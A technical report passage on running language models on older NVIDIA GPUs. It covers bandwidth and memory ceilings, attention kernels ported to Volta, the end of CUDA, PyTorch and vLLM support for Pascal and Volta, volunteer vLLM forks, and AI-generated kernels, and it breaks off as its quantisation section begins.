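# Running capable language models on older accelerators: hardware efficiency compared with algorithmic compression

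## What limits a language model on an older accelerator

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one small piece at a time. Its weights, or parameters, are billions of numbers that hold what it learned in training and stay fixed afterward. Running a trained model is called inference, and it is usually done on an accelerator, a chip built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). NVIDIA is the largest maker, and its generations include Pascal (2016), Volta (2017), Turing (2018), Ampere (2020), Hopper (2022), Blackwell (2024) and now Rubin. In this report, "older accelerators" means NVIDIA cards from Pascal to Ampere and rival chips of the same age. Many are still in use. *SparkAttention* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes Volta cards as still common in the clusters of the major cloud providers.

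Running a model of a given ability has become much cheaper, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) attributes this to economic forces, more efficient hardware and more efficient algorithms. The owner of an old card can use only some of these. How much of a model's ability on such a card comes from using the hardware better, and how much from making the model smaller or less demanding to run?

### Newer chips and better use of the same chip

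In one sense, "hardware efficiency" means that newer chips do more work per dollar or per watt. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of newly bought AI chips has grown by about 49% a year, and its *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the rate per watt. These gains don't improve a Volta card that a university bought in 2018, because its memory, wiring and arithmetic circuits were fixed when it was made.

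Hardware efficiency can also mean software that gets more out of the same chip. Xu and colleagues wrote a library for attention, one of the main operations in a language model, for Volta's V100 card. In end-to-end tests, models ran on average 1.80 times as fast as with PyTorch, the standard deep-learning framework, on the same card. They designed the library for training, but the result shows that software can speed up an older card.

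On its page for a server with eight Blackwell chips, NVIDIA gives a cost of $0.02 per million tokens for GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available model from OpenAI. NVIDIA says software has cut that cost fivefold since Blackwell's launch, which implies a launch cost of about $0.10. It gives a cost of $0.09 for Hopper, the previous generation, or about 4.5 times the current Blackwell cost. A new Blackwell server with its original software was therefore no cheaper per token than a Hopper server with the software of April 2026. These are a vendor's figures, and the comparison between generations also changes the serving software, so the factor of 4.5 doesn't measure the chip alone. Even so, the figures suggest that software improvements on the same chip can matter as much as a new generation.

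### From prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt. All its tokens are available at once, so the accelerator can handle them in parallel and apply each weight it fetches from memory to every token in the prompt. In decode, the model produces the answer. Each new token depends on the one before it, so the accelerator has to run the entire network again for every token. With a single user, it applies each weight it fetches to only one token.

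Attention complicates decode. It is the mechanism by which a token draws on the tokens before it, and for this it needs two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every attention layer. Recomputing them at each step would be very wasteful, so the serving software (the runtime) keeps them in the card's memory as the KV cache. The cache grows with the conversation:

bytes per token of context = 2 × layers × key-value heads × size of each head × bytes per number

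Meta's eight-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1 8B, has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, each token of context takes up 131,072 bytes, so a conversation of 8,000 tokens needs about one gigabyte.

A server usually serves several people at once. Batching runs their requests through the network together, so that reading the weights once produces a token for each request. Because answers differ in length, a fixed batch would leave slots empty until its longest answer was complete. Han and Qu (2026), in *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate*, describe the usual remedy, continuous batching, in which the runtime replaces each finished request with a waiting one as soon as its answer ends.

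### Memory capacity

A model has to fit in the accelerator's memory before its speed matters. The weights take up the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter, which is two in the common 16-bit formats. A model with eight billion parameters therefore needs 16 GB for its weights alone, which fills a 16 GB card and leaves no room for the KV cache. On a 24 GB card, the remaining 8 GB would hold about 61,000 tokens of context for Llama 3.1 8B, shared among all users. The runtime also needs working space, which reduces that number.

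Han and Qu reached this limit on the RTX A5000, an Ampere workstation card with 24 GiB of memory. As they raised the number of simultaneous users, the 16-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B hit what they call a memory cliff in every independent run. A version with four-bit weights, which take about 5.7 GiB instead of 16, sustained roughly four times as many users without failed requests.

Memory capacity also limits which models can be considered. *Bench360* (Stuhlmann, Fadel Argerich and Fürst, 2025) set a budget of 24 GB and looked for the largest version of each model family that would fit. For Google's Gemma 2, that was 9 billion parameters at 16 bits or 27 billion at four bits. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the corresponding sizes were 7 billion and 32 billion.

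A model that does not fit in the accelerator's memory can leave some of its weights in the host computer's main memory and fetch them when needed, but this is so slow that capacity is effectively a hard limit for most purposes. NVIDIA (2019) lists 900 GB/s for the V100's memory and 32 GB/s for the PCIe link that connects the card to the rest of the machine, so fetching weights over the link takes about 28 times as long as reading them from the card's own memory.

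### Memory bandwidth and the decode ceiling

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes that a card can read from its own memory per second. A dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token, forces the card to read all of them at each decode step. For a single user this gives a simple upper bound on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A model with eight billion parameters at 16 bits requires the card to read 16 GB per token. A V100, with a bandwidth of 900 GB/s, can therefore produce at most 900 ÷ 16, or about 56 tokens per second. NVIDIA lists the Hopper-generation H100 at 3,350 GB/s, which puts its ceiling at about 209. The ceiling is about 22 for the P40, a Pascal card, and about 58 for the RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020. The 3090 has a slightly higher ceiling than the V100, a former data-centre flagship, because for a given model the ceiling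 depends only on bandwidth.

Real speeds fall below the ceiling. No memory system delivers its full rated bandwidth, and NVIDIA's figure of 95% for the V100 would lower the ceiling from 56 to 53 tokens per second. The KV cache also lowers it, since attention reads the cache at every step. With 32,000 tokens of context, which requires the 32 GB version of the V100, Llama 3.1 8B reads about 4.2 GB more per step, and the ceiling drops to about 45 tokens per second. Delays between operations slow generation further, by an amount that depends on the software.

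Batching raises the total. If B users each have a cache of K bytes and the weights take up W bytes, one step reads W + B × K bytes and yields B tokens:

total tokens per second ≤ B × bandwidth ÷ (W + B × K)

A 32 GB V100 serving 32 users, each with 1,000 tokens of context, can generate at most about 1,430 tokens per second in total. That is roughly 25 times the single-user figure, and each user still receives up to 45 tokens per second. A card that seems slow for one user can therefore perform respectably in a server, and a speed-up measured at a large batch size may not carry over to one person's chats.

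### Arithmetic speed and arithmetic intensity

The remaining limit is arithmetic. Each weight is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a dense model with eight billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token. The V100's peak is 125 trillion operations per second (125 TFLOPS), enough for about 7,800 tokens per second. Memory bandwidth limits a single user to 56 tokens per second, so more than 99% of the card's arithmetic capacity is idle during single-user decode.

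Arithmetic speed limits prefill much more than memory bandwidth does. A 4,000-token prompt needs about 64 trillion operations, which take a V100 at least half a second and an H100 at least 0.065 seconds. Reading the weights once takes the V100 only 0.018 seconds. These estimates leave out attention's comparisons between pairs of tokens, whose number grows with the square of the prompt's length, making long prompts slower still.

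Arithmetic intensity expresses the difference in a single number: the operations that a program performs for each byte it reads from memory. In single-user decode at 16 bits, two operations go with each two-byte weight, so the intensity is 1. With a batch of B users it is about B for the part of the work that involves the weights. In prefill it is roughly the number of tokens in the prompt. Every card has a matching ratio of its own:

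crossover = peak operations per second ÷ bytes per second

Memory bandwidth limits the speed of a workload that performs fewer operations per byte than the crossover, and arithmetic throughput limits one that performs more. For the V100, the crossover is 125 trillion operations per second ÷ 900 billion bytes per second, or about 139 operations per byte. For the H100, it is about 295. This analysis is called the roofline model, and Stuhlmann and colleagues cite it for the point that memory and computation are the two main bottlenecks in inference.

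In principle, a V100 would stop being limited by bandwidth at a batch of about 139, but memory capacity usually makes a batch that large impractical. On the 32 GB version, 139 conversations with Llama 3.1 8B could hold fewer than 900 tokens each before the memory was full. Attention over the cache also gains little from a larger batch, because each conversation has its own keys and values to read. The rule that decode depends on bandwidth and prefill on arithmetic, which Han and Qu also state, therefore holds over a wider range than the crossover suggests. Very short prompts are an exception, because prefill with only a dozen tokens also spends most of its time reading weights.

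An older card lags least when the prompt is short and the output is long. The H100 has 3.7 times the V100's bandwidth, which limits generation, but 7.9 times its arithmetic speed, which limits prompt processing. For a 4,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the ceilings above give about 9.4 seconds on the V100 and 2.5 on the H100, a factor of 3.8. For a 16,000-token document and a 50-token summary, they give 2.9 seconds and 0.5, a factor of nearly 6.

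### The cards compared

The table compares four older generations with two newer ones. Peak speeds are for dense matrices in 16-bit arithmetic, except on the P40. The last column covers tensor cores, the parts of an NVIDIA GPU that multiply small matrices at high speed. They work only in the number formats that NVIDIA built into them. FP means floating-point, INT means integer, and the digits give the number of bits. BF16 is a 16-bit format with the range of a 32-bit number, and TF32 is a 32-bit format with reduced precision.

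| Card | Generation, year | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Peak speed (TFLOPS) | Crossover (operations per byte) | Tensor-core formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P40 | Pascal, 2016 | 24 | 346 | 11.8 (FP32) | 34 | No tensor cores |
| V100 SXM2 | Volta, 2017 | 16 or 32 | 900 | 125 | 139 | FP16 |
| T4 | Turing, 2018 | 16 | 300 | 65 | 217 | FP16, INT8, INT4, INT1 |
| A100 SXM | Ampere, 2020 | 40 or 80 | 1,555 or 2,039 | 312 | 201 or 153 | FP64, TF32, BF16, FP16, INT8, INT4, INT1 |
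| RTX 3090 | Ampere, 2020 | 24 | 936 | 71 | 76 | TF32, BF16, FP16, INT8, INT4, INT1 |
| H100 SXM | Hopper, 2022 | 80 | 3,350 | 989 | 295 | FP64, TF32, BF16, FP16, FP8, INT8 |
| B200 | Blackwell, 2024 | 180 | about 8,000 | 2,250 | 281 | FP64, TF32, BF16, FP16, FP8, INT8, FP6, FP4 |

The P40's figures come from NVIDIA's *New Pascal GPUs Accelerate Inference in the Data Center*, and the T4's come from a datasheet by NVIDIA (2018). NVIDIA's product page for the T4 lists a slightly higher bandwidth of "320+" GB/s. For the RTX 3090, NVIDIA gives 71 TFLOPS when the tensor cores add up their results in 32 bits and 142 TFLOPS when they use 16. The lists of formats for Volta, Turing, the A100, Hopper and Blackwell also come from NVIDIA.

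NVIDIA often advertises a peak speed that is twice the dense one. Since Ampere, its tensor cores can skip zeros if two out of every four weights are zero, which doubles the nominal rate. A model gains from this only if someone has pruned its weights to that pattern. The A100's datasheet lists both speeds, 312 TFLOPS dense and 624 with sparsity. For the H100, NVIDIA's page lists 1,979, and Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, gives the dense figure of 989. For the B200, NVIDIA gives only a total for eight chips with sparsity, 36,000 TFLOPS, which comes to 2,250 per chip without sparsity.

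Narrower number formats further inflate comparisons between accelerator generations. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* lists 9,000 dense TFLOPS for the chip in FP4, 72 times the V100's 125 in FP16. When both chips use FP16, the B200's throughput is 18 times the V100's. Its memory bandwidth, which determines decoding speed for a single user, is about 9 times as high. Much of the advertised progress in accelerators is therefore in arithmetic throughput that single-user decoding cannot use, or in formats that older tensor cores do not support.

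An old card can use compressed weights even if its hardware can't multiply in the compressed format. Software can store the weights in four bits and expand them to FP16 just before the multiplication, which saves memory and bandwidth but no arithmetic. Native support for a format does matter for prefill and large batches, where arithmetic is the limit. Newer hardware sometimes drops a format. NVIDIA's table for Hopper omits INT4, which Turing and the A100 support. Software can also support fewer formats than the hardware does. NVIDIA's *Support Matrix* for TensorRT-RTX, one of its current runtimes, rules out 8-bit and 4-bit weights on a Turing gaming card whose tensor cores can multiply both.

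The P40 is much slower when a program uses the wrong number format. The card has no tensor cores, and a hardware listing, *NVIDIA Tesla P40 Specs*, gives its FP16 speed as only 0.18 TFLOPS, about one sixty-fifth of its FP32 speed. A program that did its arithmetic in FP16 would generate at most 11 tokens per second with an eight-billion-parameter model, half of what the card's bandwidth allows, so arithmetic would be the bottleneck even for a single user. Software can avoid this by reading the same 16-bit weights and converting them to FP32 before multiplying. The P40 also has fast 8-bit integer instructions, with a peak of 47 trillion operations per second, for programs that can use them.

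### Four ways to do more with the same card

Four kinds of improvement can help an old card within these limits. Better kernels (the programs that run single operations on the accelerator) and better serving software bring its real speed closer to the ceilings and waste less of its memory. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, so a larger model fits and each decode step reads fewer bytes. Changes to the model's architecture reduce what the card must read per token, for instance by using only some of the weights for each token or by shrinking the KV cache. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and better training in general make a model of a given size more capable, so a smaller model can do work that used to need more memory than the card has.

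## Kernels, serving software and vendor support for old cards

Better kernels and runtimes help an old card only if someone has written them for its generation. NVIDIA and the main open-source projects are ending that work for Pascal and Volta, although volunteers have continued some of it.

### How a fused kernel saves memory traffic

A GPU's main memory is larger but slower than the on-chip memory beside its arithmetic units. For the A100, *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) gives a main-memory bandwidth of 1.5 to 2.0 TB/s and cites an estimate of about 19 TB/s for the on-chip memory. The on-chip memory holds 192 KB for each of the chip's 108 processing units, or about 20 MB in all.

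A kernel usually loads its inputs from main memory, does its arithmetic and writes the result back. If a program runs three simple operations as three kernels, the data make that round trip three times. Kernel fusion combines the operations into one kernel, so the card does the same arithmetic but the data make the trip only once. This helps most with operations that do little arithmetic per byte, which in a language model means nearly everything except the large matrix products.

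Attention is the best-known example. For a sequence of N tokens, the model computes a query, a key and a value for each token, each a list of d numbers, and stacks them into three matrices, Q, K and V. The plain method then takes three steps:

S = Q × Kᵀ

P = softmax(S)

O = P × V

S holds a score for every pair of tokens, which measures how relevant one is to the other. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its row, so the weights in each row are positive and add up to one. The output, O, is a weighted average of the values.

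S and P each have N × N entries, and the plain method writes both to main memory and reads them back. For GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, with 1,024 tokens and 64 numbers per query, each of these matrices is 16 times the size of Q. Their size grows with the square of the sequence length. In a model with 32 attention heads, each of which computes its own scores, a sequence of 16,384 tokens needs about 17 GB for S at 16 bits and as much again for P, so a 32 GB V100 can't hold both. Xu and colleagues found that PyTorch's 16-bit attention ran out of memory on that card as sequences grew longer.

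FlashAttention never stores either matrix in main memory. It splits Q, K and V into tiles small enough for the on-chip memory, computes the scores for one tile, uses them immediately and discards them. Softmax makes this difficult because it needs the total of an entire row, and a tile contains only part of one. Kernels also subtract the row's largest score before taking exponentials, since FP16 can't represent numbers above 65,504 and e¹² is larger than that. This maximum isn't available either until the kernel has processed the whole row.

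Online softmax solves both problems with two running numbers for each row: m, the largest score so far, and ℓ, the sum of e^(score − m) over the scores so far. If the next tile has a maximum of m′ and a sum of ℓ′, the kernel updates them as follows:

m_new = max(m, m′)

ℓ_new = e^(m − m_new) × ℓ + e^(m′ − m_new) × ℓ′

It corrects the partial output O in the same way, where E′ stands for the new tile's exponentials and V′ for its values:

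O_new = [e^(m − m_new) × ℓ × O + e^(m′ − m_new) × E′ × V′] ÷ ℓ_new

Suppose a row has the scores 1 and 3 in its first tile and 2 and 5 in its second. After the first tile, m is 3 and ℓ is e⁻² + 1, or 1.135. The second tile has a maximum of 5 and a sum of e⁻³ + 1, or 1.050. The update gives e⁻² × 1.135 + 1.050, or 1.203, the same sum softmax would compute from all four scores at once. FlashAttention therefore computes attention exactly, unlike many earlier methods that saved arithmetic by approximating it.

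Dao and colleagues measured the effect on an A100 for one training step of attention in a medium-sized GPT-2. Memory traffic fell from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB, and the time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Arithmetic rose by 13%, because the kernel recomputes the scores when training needs them again. That is a good trade on any card whose speed is limited mainly by memory access.

Stanford CRFM's *FlashAttention-2* (2023) reports that the first version of FlashAttention reached up to 124 TFLOPS on an A100, or 40% of the card's peak, and that a complete rewrite reached up to 230, or 74%. The rewrite gained speed by running more of the work in parallel and dividing it up better within the chip. It also relies on instructions that Volta cards lack.

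### Why the kernel does not carry over to Volta

Tensor cores accept only matrices of fixed shapes, which differ between GPU generations. FlashAttention-2 uses the m16n8k16 instruction, which multiplies a 16 × 16 matrix by a 16 × 8 matrix and adds the product to a 16 × 8 matrix of running totals. The V100 has only m8n8k4, which multiplies an 8 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 8 matrix. *FastAttention* (Lin, Yu et al., 2024) identifies FlashAttention-2's hard-coded use of m16n8k16 as the main obstacle to running it on Volta, the V100's architecture.

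Each instruction shape has its own arrangement of data, so a port has to change more than the instruction's name. A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32. On Ampere, all 32 work together on one matrix product. On Volta, eight threads share a product and the group computes four products side by side, so each thread holds different matrix entries than it would on Ampere. The parts of FlashAttention-2 that compute the softmax, hide later tokens from earlier ones and rearrange data all depend on the Ampere arrangement, so a port has to replace them too. FlashAttention-2 describes its data layouts with NVIDIA's CuTe library. Lin and colleagues found that the library had no examples of the layouts they needed for Volta and had to work them out from its source code.

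Attention also performs two matrix products in a row, and the scores from the first pass through softmax before entering the second. On Volta, the tensor core can return its results in one arrangement and expect its inputs in another, so Xu and colleagues wrote two versions of their library, SparkAttention. One adds up the products in 16 bits, which leaves the data almost in the right place but requires a conversion to 32 bits for the softmax. Without this conversion, the average error was about 0.1, on values mostly below 1. The other version adds up the products in 32 bits and makes the threads exchange values before the second product. The two were about equally fast, but the average relative error was 0.035% for the 32-bit version and 0.76% for the 16-bit version, compared with 0.065% for PyTorch's own 16-bit attention.

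Sources disagree about whether FlashAttention-2 supports Turing. Xu and colleagues write that it supports Turing and all later generations, while Lin and colleagues write that it needs Ampere. *vLLM Kaggle validated binaries* documents an August 2026 test on two Turing T4 cards that supports Lin and colleagues' claim. FlashAttention-2 was unavailable, and the runtime switched to an attention kernel written in Triton, a language whose compiler generates code for several generations of GPU. Pascal has no tensor cores, so its kernels have to do the whole computation with ordinary arithmetic.

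### From a faster kernel to a faster model

Xu and colleagues tested SparkAttention on a 32 GB V100 with random data and sequences of 512 to 16,384 tokens. The forward pass of attention, which computes its output, ran on average 4.55 times as fast as in PyTorch, and at best 9.17 times as fast. The backward pass, which is used only in training, ran 3.44 times as fast on average. When they replaced only the attention kernel in one complete layer of a model, the layer's forward pass ran 1.80 times as fast on average. They call this figure end-to-end, although it covers neither a full model nor a full training step.

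Amdahl's law explains the gap. The computer architect Gene Amdahl published the argument behind it in 1967. If a fraction p of the original running time goes to the part that someone improves, and that part becomes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ s]

With s = 4.55 and an overall speed-up of 1.80, p is about 0.57, so attention took up a little over half of the layer's time. The rest ran no faster than before. Even an attention kernel that took no time would have made the layer only 2.3 times as fast. The calculation is rough because both figures are averages over different sequence lengths. Attention takes a larger share of the time in long sequences, which is why the best result for the whole layer, 2.46, is above that limit.

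The same experiment also shows that the other operations matter. The attention kernel in NVIDIA's older inference library, FasterTransformer, is less specialised for the V100 than SparkAttention's, but the library fuses other operations and tunes its matrix products. FasterTransformer was faster than SparkAttention with an attention head dimension of 64 and slower with 128.

Attention usually takes a much smaller share of the time in text generation than in these tests. The large score matrix arises only when the card processes many tokens at once, in prefill or training. In decode, each sequence has one new query and so only one row of scores, and most of the time goes to reading the weights. With 1,000 tokens of context, the KV cache adds less than 1% to the 16 GB of weights that Llama 3.1 8B reads per step, so a perfect attention kernel would make almost no difference. With 32,000 tokens,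 the cache makes up about 21% of the bytes read, and a perfect kernel would make decoding about 1.26 times as fast. Both estimates assume that the old attention kernel uses memory as efficiently as the rest of the model. If it is less efficient, attention takes a larger share of the time and replacing the kernel gains more.

### A port for inference

Lin and colleagues ported FlashAttention-2 to the V100 for inference and compared it with xformers, a library that already had a version of FlashAttention for that card. Without the mask that hides later tokens, their kernel was 1.03 times as fast at 2,000 tokens and 1.17 times as fast at 16,000. With the mask, which text generators use, it was up to 1.43 times as fast. These gains are much smaller than SparkAttention's, mainly because xformers was a better baseline. Most of the benefit comes from having any fused kernel for the card, and replacing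 it with a better one adds less.

They also measured complete models on eight V100s. With their kernel, FasterTransformer ran Huawei's PanGu-38B up to 1.46 times as fast as it did unmodified, and PanGu-71B up to 1.28 times as fast. The whole-model gain of 1.46 can exceed the kernel's own maximum of 1.43 because the kernel was compared with xformers instead. Their latency test measures the time to read a prompt and produce a single token, which is almost entirely prefill, so long answers would gain less.

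The port also raised the maximum prompt length on the eight cards from 16,000 tokens to 256,000. When the KV cache no longer fits on the cards, the software keeps the cache for some layers in the host computer's memory. The usual approach copies that cache back to the card at every step over the slow PCIe link. Lin and colleagues instead had the host's CPU calculate attention for those layers, so that only the small result had to cross the link. At 256,000 tokens this took 37.8 milliseconds per layer, compared with 54.9 for the usual approach, but that was still about nine times the 4.1 milliseconds needed for a layer whose cache was on the card.

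### What the runtime adds

Kernels determine how long each step takes, but throughput also depends on how much useful work the runtime fits into that step. Continuous batching keeps the batch full by immediately replacing each finished request with a waiting one. Suppose a server starts four requests together, whose answers turn out to be 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 tokens long. A fixed batch runs for 1,000 steps and has room for 4,000 tokens, but it produces only 1,600. On a card whose speed depends on reading the weights, a step takes almost as long with one request as with four. With enough requests waiting, continuous batching would produce up to 2.5 times as many tokens in the same time.

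A full batch needs memory for its KV caches, but the length of each answer isn't known in advance. Early serving systems reserved one continuous stretch of memory per request, large enough for the longest answer allowed. In 2023, Woosuk Kwon and colleagues introduced a better method, PagedAttention, together with vLLM, now one of the most widely used open-source runtimes. PagedAttention divides the cache into small blocks and gives a request another block only when the last one is full. The blocks can be anywhere in memory, and a table records their locations. Requests that begin with the same text can share the blocks for that text.

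A 32 GB V100 running Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits has at most 16 GB left for the cache. If the runtime reserves space for 8,192 tokens per request, the card can hold 14 requests. If each conversation uses 1,000 tokens and the runtime allocates space in blocks of 16 tokens, it can hold about 120. This raises the limit that memory bandwidth sets on the card's total throughput from about 710 to about 3,400 tokens per second. No kernel for a single operation could produce a gain that large, but only a server with many users would benefit.

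The runtime can also speed up decoding for a single user by shortening the pauses between kernels. Each decode step consists of many short kernels, and the computer's main processor has to start each one. On a fast card, the pauses can last as long as the kernels themselves. CUDA graphs remove most of them: the runtime records the sequence of kernels once, then starts all of it with a single command. In *From 25 to 283 tok/s*, Ollman tested this on two RTX 3090s with a four-bit version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. At first the recording step ran out of memory, and Ollman had to turn it off. Ollman then reduced the share of memory that vLLM could claim from 92% to 83% and limited it to eight simultaneous requests. With recording back on, the speed rose from 25 to 43 tokens per second, still well below the 139 or so that the two cards' combined bandwidth would allow.

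These features also make porting harder. With a paged cache, the attention kernel has to find its keys and values through the table of blocks, so a kernel that works in a laboratory test can't be used in vLLM until someone writes a paged version for the old card.

### The end of vendor support

GPU software comes in layers. The driver lets programs use the card. The compiler in NVIDIA's CUDA Toolkit turns a kernel's source code into machine code for a particular GPU generation. Libraries such as cuDNN supply ready-made kernels. PyTorch uses these libraries, and vLLM uses PyTorch. NVIDIA gives each generation a number called its compute capability, which is 5.x for Maxwell (2014), 6.x for Pascal, 7.0 for Volta, 7.5 for Turing and 8.x for most of Ampere and its close relatives.

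NVIDIA's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support* explains that the compiler in CUDA 13.0 cannot build programs for GPUs with compute capability below 7.5, which include Maxwell, Pascal and Volta cards. Programs built with older toolkits still run on these cards, but new versions of those programs need an older compiler. The last driver branch for these cards, 580, came out with CUDA 13.0, and NVIDIA supports it until mid-2028. After that, the driver will presumably still run, but without the security fixes that a company or university needs.

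Software higher in the stack then dropped support too. PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11* explains that PyTorch could not update cuDNN without dropping Volta, because newer versions of cuDNN no longer supported it. For a while PyTorch still published a separate version for CUDA 12.6 that covered Maxwell, Pascal and Volta, but its *Notice* (2026) announces the end of that version. PyTorch 2.14 is the last release with ready-made packages for these three generations, and the daily test versions ended on September 7, 2026. The developers asked V100 owners in particular for feedback, because the V100 is the most widely deployed of the affected cards.

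vLLM ended its support at about the same time. The documentation for version 0.18.1, vLLM's *GPU*, accepted compute capability 7.0 and named the V100 as an example. In its current documentation, vLLM requires 7.5. In *Support for V100 (sm 70) on vllm 0.20*, a user of the project's forum describes trying to install version 0.20.0 on a V100 server and failing even with CUDA 12.6. For AMD's data-centre cards, vLLM's list of supported hardware starts with the MI200 series of 2021, so AMD's cards from the V100's time have no official support either.

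| Generation | CUDA 13 compiler | Ready-made PyTorch 2.15 | Current vLLM | FlashAttention-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal | No | No | No | No |
| Volta | No | No | No | Only through ports |
| Turing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not on the T4 |
| Ampere | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Software support can matter more to the owner of an old card than any number on the datasheet. The T4 runs current software without special effort, unlike the V100, which has three times the memory bandwidth. The V100's Volta architecture is only a year older than the T4's Turing.

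### What still works on Pascal and Volta

The simplest option is to stop updating. PyTorch 2.14 remains available for CUDA 12.6, and vLLM 0.18.1 still lists the V100. But new models often need new versions of the runtime, so a server that stays on old software gradually loses access to better models, including the small ones that would suit its memory best.

The second option is to build PyTorch from source, which its developers call the supported path for these cards from version 2.15. The user installs a CUDA 12 toolkit, names the card's generation in a setting and compiles the whole framework. The developers will keep compiling one CUDA 12.6 version in their automatic tests to catch changes that break the build, but these tests don't ensure good speed. New kernels may not support Volta even if the framework still compiles.

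llama.cpp avoids most of these dependencies. It is an open-source program in C and C++ that brings its own kernels and doesn't use PyTorch, so an owner needs only a working driver and a CUDA toolkit that still supports the card. It is also the basis of Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. As of January 2025, Ollama's *GPU* documentation listed every NVIDIA card from compute capability 5.0 upwards, which includes Maxwell, Pascal and Volta. llama.cpp mainly serves one user or a few, and a server with dozens of users gains more from vLLM's batching and memory management.

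Finally, an owner can use a version of vLLM that volunteers have adapted. sasha0552's *vllm ci* offered builds for Pascal at around version 0.5, with patched copies of vLLM and Triton. Several more recent projects adapt vLLM for the V100.

### Restoring support: 1Cat-vLLM

1CatAI's *1Cat-vLLM* is a fork (modified copy) of vLLM for the V100. It had to replace the parts of vLLM that contain code for particular GPU generations. For matrix products, it adapts kernels for four-bit weights from TurboMind, the engine of LMDeploy, another open-source runtime. For attention, it adds a V100 version of FlashAttention with separate code for prefill and decode. It also changes how the runtime divides memory. For a single user with a long context, it trims the cache to what one conversation needs instead of reserving space for many, and for the largest model it processes the prompt in smaller pieces to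 leave working space. Most of the rest of vLLM, including the interface that other programs use, needed only smaller fixes.

The fork runs models from 2026, which official vLLM can no longer run on these cards. 1CatAI gives the following default configurations, all for 32 GB cards, four-bit weights and contexts of up to 262,144 tokens:

| Model | V100s | Simultaneous requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | 1 |
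| Qwen3.6-27B with multi-token prediction | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with multi-token prediction | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 4 | 1 |

Multi-token prediction lets the model draft several tokens ahead and check them together. The last two models are mixtures of experts, which use only about 3 billion and 10 billion of their weights, respectively, for each token. The 122-billion-parameter model occupies at least 61 GB at four bits, so it needs all four cards.

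Most of the fork's configurations in the table serve one request at a time, giving up vLLM's main advantage over simpler programs. 1CatAI recommends allowing more only after testing with the actual workload. Support for eight-bit floating-point weights is experimental, as is an alternative path for 16-bit matrix products. The fork also has an attention path that reads the paged cache directly during prefill, but 1CatAI leaves it off by default because it can't vouch for the quality of the output. The first request after startup can take one to three minutes while the software compiles kernels and records its graphs.

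1CatAI publishes these settings without a table of speeds, so the hardware limits are the only guide to expected performance. At four bits, the weights of a 27-billion-parameter model take up at least 13.5 GB. Two V100s can read 1,800 GB per second and four can read 3,600, which limits a single user to about 133 and 267 tokens per second, respectively, without multi-token prediction. Real speeds will be well below that, because the cards have to exchange results in every layer and each kernel handles only a fraction of the work. Comparing measurements also requires knowing the test conditions. 1CatAI asks users who publish results to include the full launch command, the driver, the model file and the lengths of prompt and answer, and to leave out the slow first request.

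*FlashAttention for unsupported Tesla v100*, by the volunteer ai-bond, is a separate version of FlashAttention-2 for the V100 that includes the backward pass for training. *GooseLLM*, by another volunteer, haohervchb, combines that kernel with 1CatAI's work in a second fork, which runs the same two Qwen3.6 models on four V100s. Once someone has written a good kernel for an old card, others can reuse it with little extra work.

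Their dependence on older software is a weakness, however. Both forks use PyTorch's ready-made packages for CUDA 12.8, which dropped Volta support in version 2.11, so ai-bond tells users to install PyTorch 2.10. When vLLM starts to require features of a newer PyTorch, the maintainers will have to compile PyTorch themselves or rewrite the affected parts. Each new vLLM release may also bring kernels that need adapting, and support will end if the few volunteers who do this work stop.

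### Could AI write the missing kernels?

If AI could write such kernels cheaply, the end of vendor support would matter much less. *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026) notes that writing kernels by hand requires deep knowledge of a particular chip, and that a correct kernel is of little use if it is slow. AI agents can make up for some of that knowledge by trial and error. They write a kernel, run it on the card, measure its speed and try again.

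Researchers published several benchmarks of this ability in 2026. *D2K-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can turn an expert's design into an efficient kernel, which is close to what a port to Volta requires. *KernelGenBench* (2026) extends the test to different hardware platforms. Some reported gains are large. *KernelArc* (2026) reports that a system called AutoKernel made RMSNorm, a small operation that rescales numbers between layers, up to 5.29 times as fast as standard PyTorch on an H100.

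Amdahl's law applies here too. If RMSNorm took up 5% of a model's running time, making it 5.29 times as fast would speed up the whole model by only about 4%. Standard PyTorch is also an easy baseline for this operation, because it runs each step as a separate kernel and so gets none of the gains from fusion. *KernelArc* warns against comparing the speed-ups of different systems, since they used different tasks, hardware and budgets. The most important result for a V100 would be a complete set of kernels for attention and four-bit matrix products at a known cost, and a fast RMSNorm on an H100 is little evidence that this can be done. The V100 kernels don't settle that question either. ai-bond wrote one of them to learn, and deliberately avoided "Vibe Code", slang for code that a programmer lets an AI write.

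AI seems likely to help with ports in particular, because the design already exists, PyTorch supplies correct answers for comparison, and speed is easy to measure. But an agent has fewer examples to learn from for Volta than for newer chips, as Lin and colleagues found with NVIDIA's own library, and it needs a working V100 with an old toolkit to test on. Its tests also have to be strict about accuracy, because the version of SparkAttention without the conversion to 32 bits ran without crashing, and only a comparison with more precise arithmetic revealed that its results were wrong.

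## Quantisation: fewer bits per weight

Quantisation most often stores weights in four bits instead of 16, which cuts the memory a model needs and the bytes the card reads at each decode step to about a quarter. It also introduces a small error in nearly every weight and adds the work of converting the stored codes back into numbers the card can multiply.

### Scales, rounding and groups

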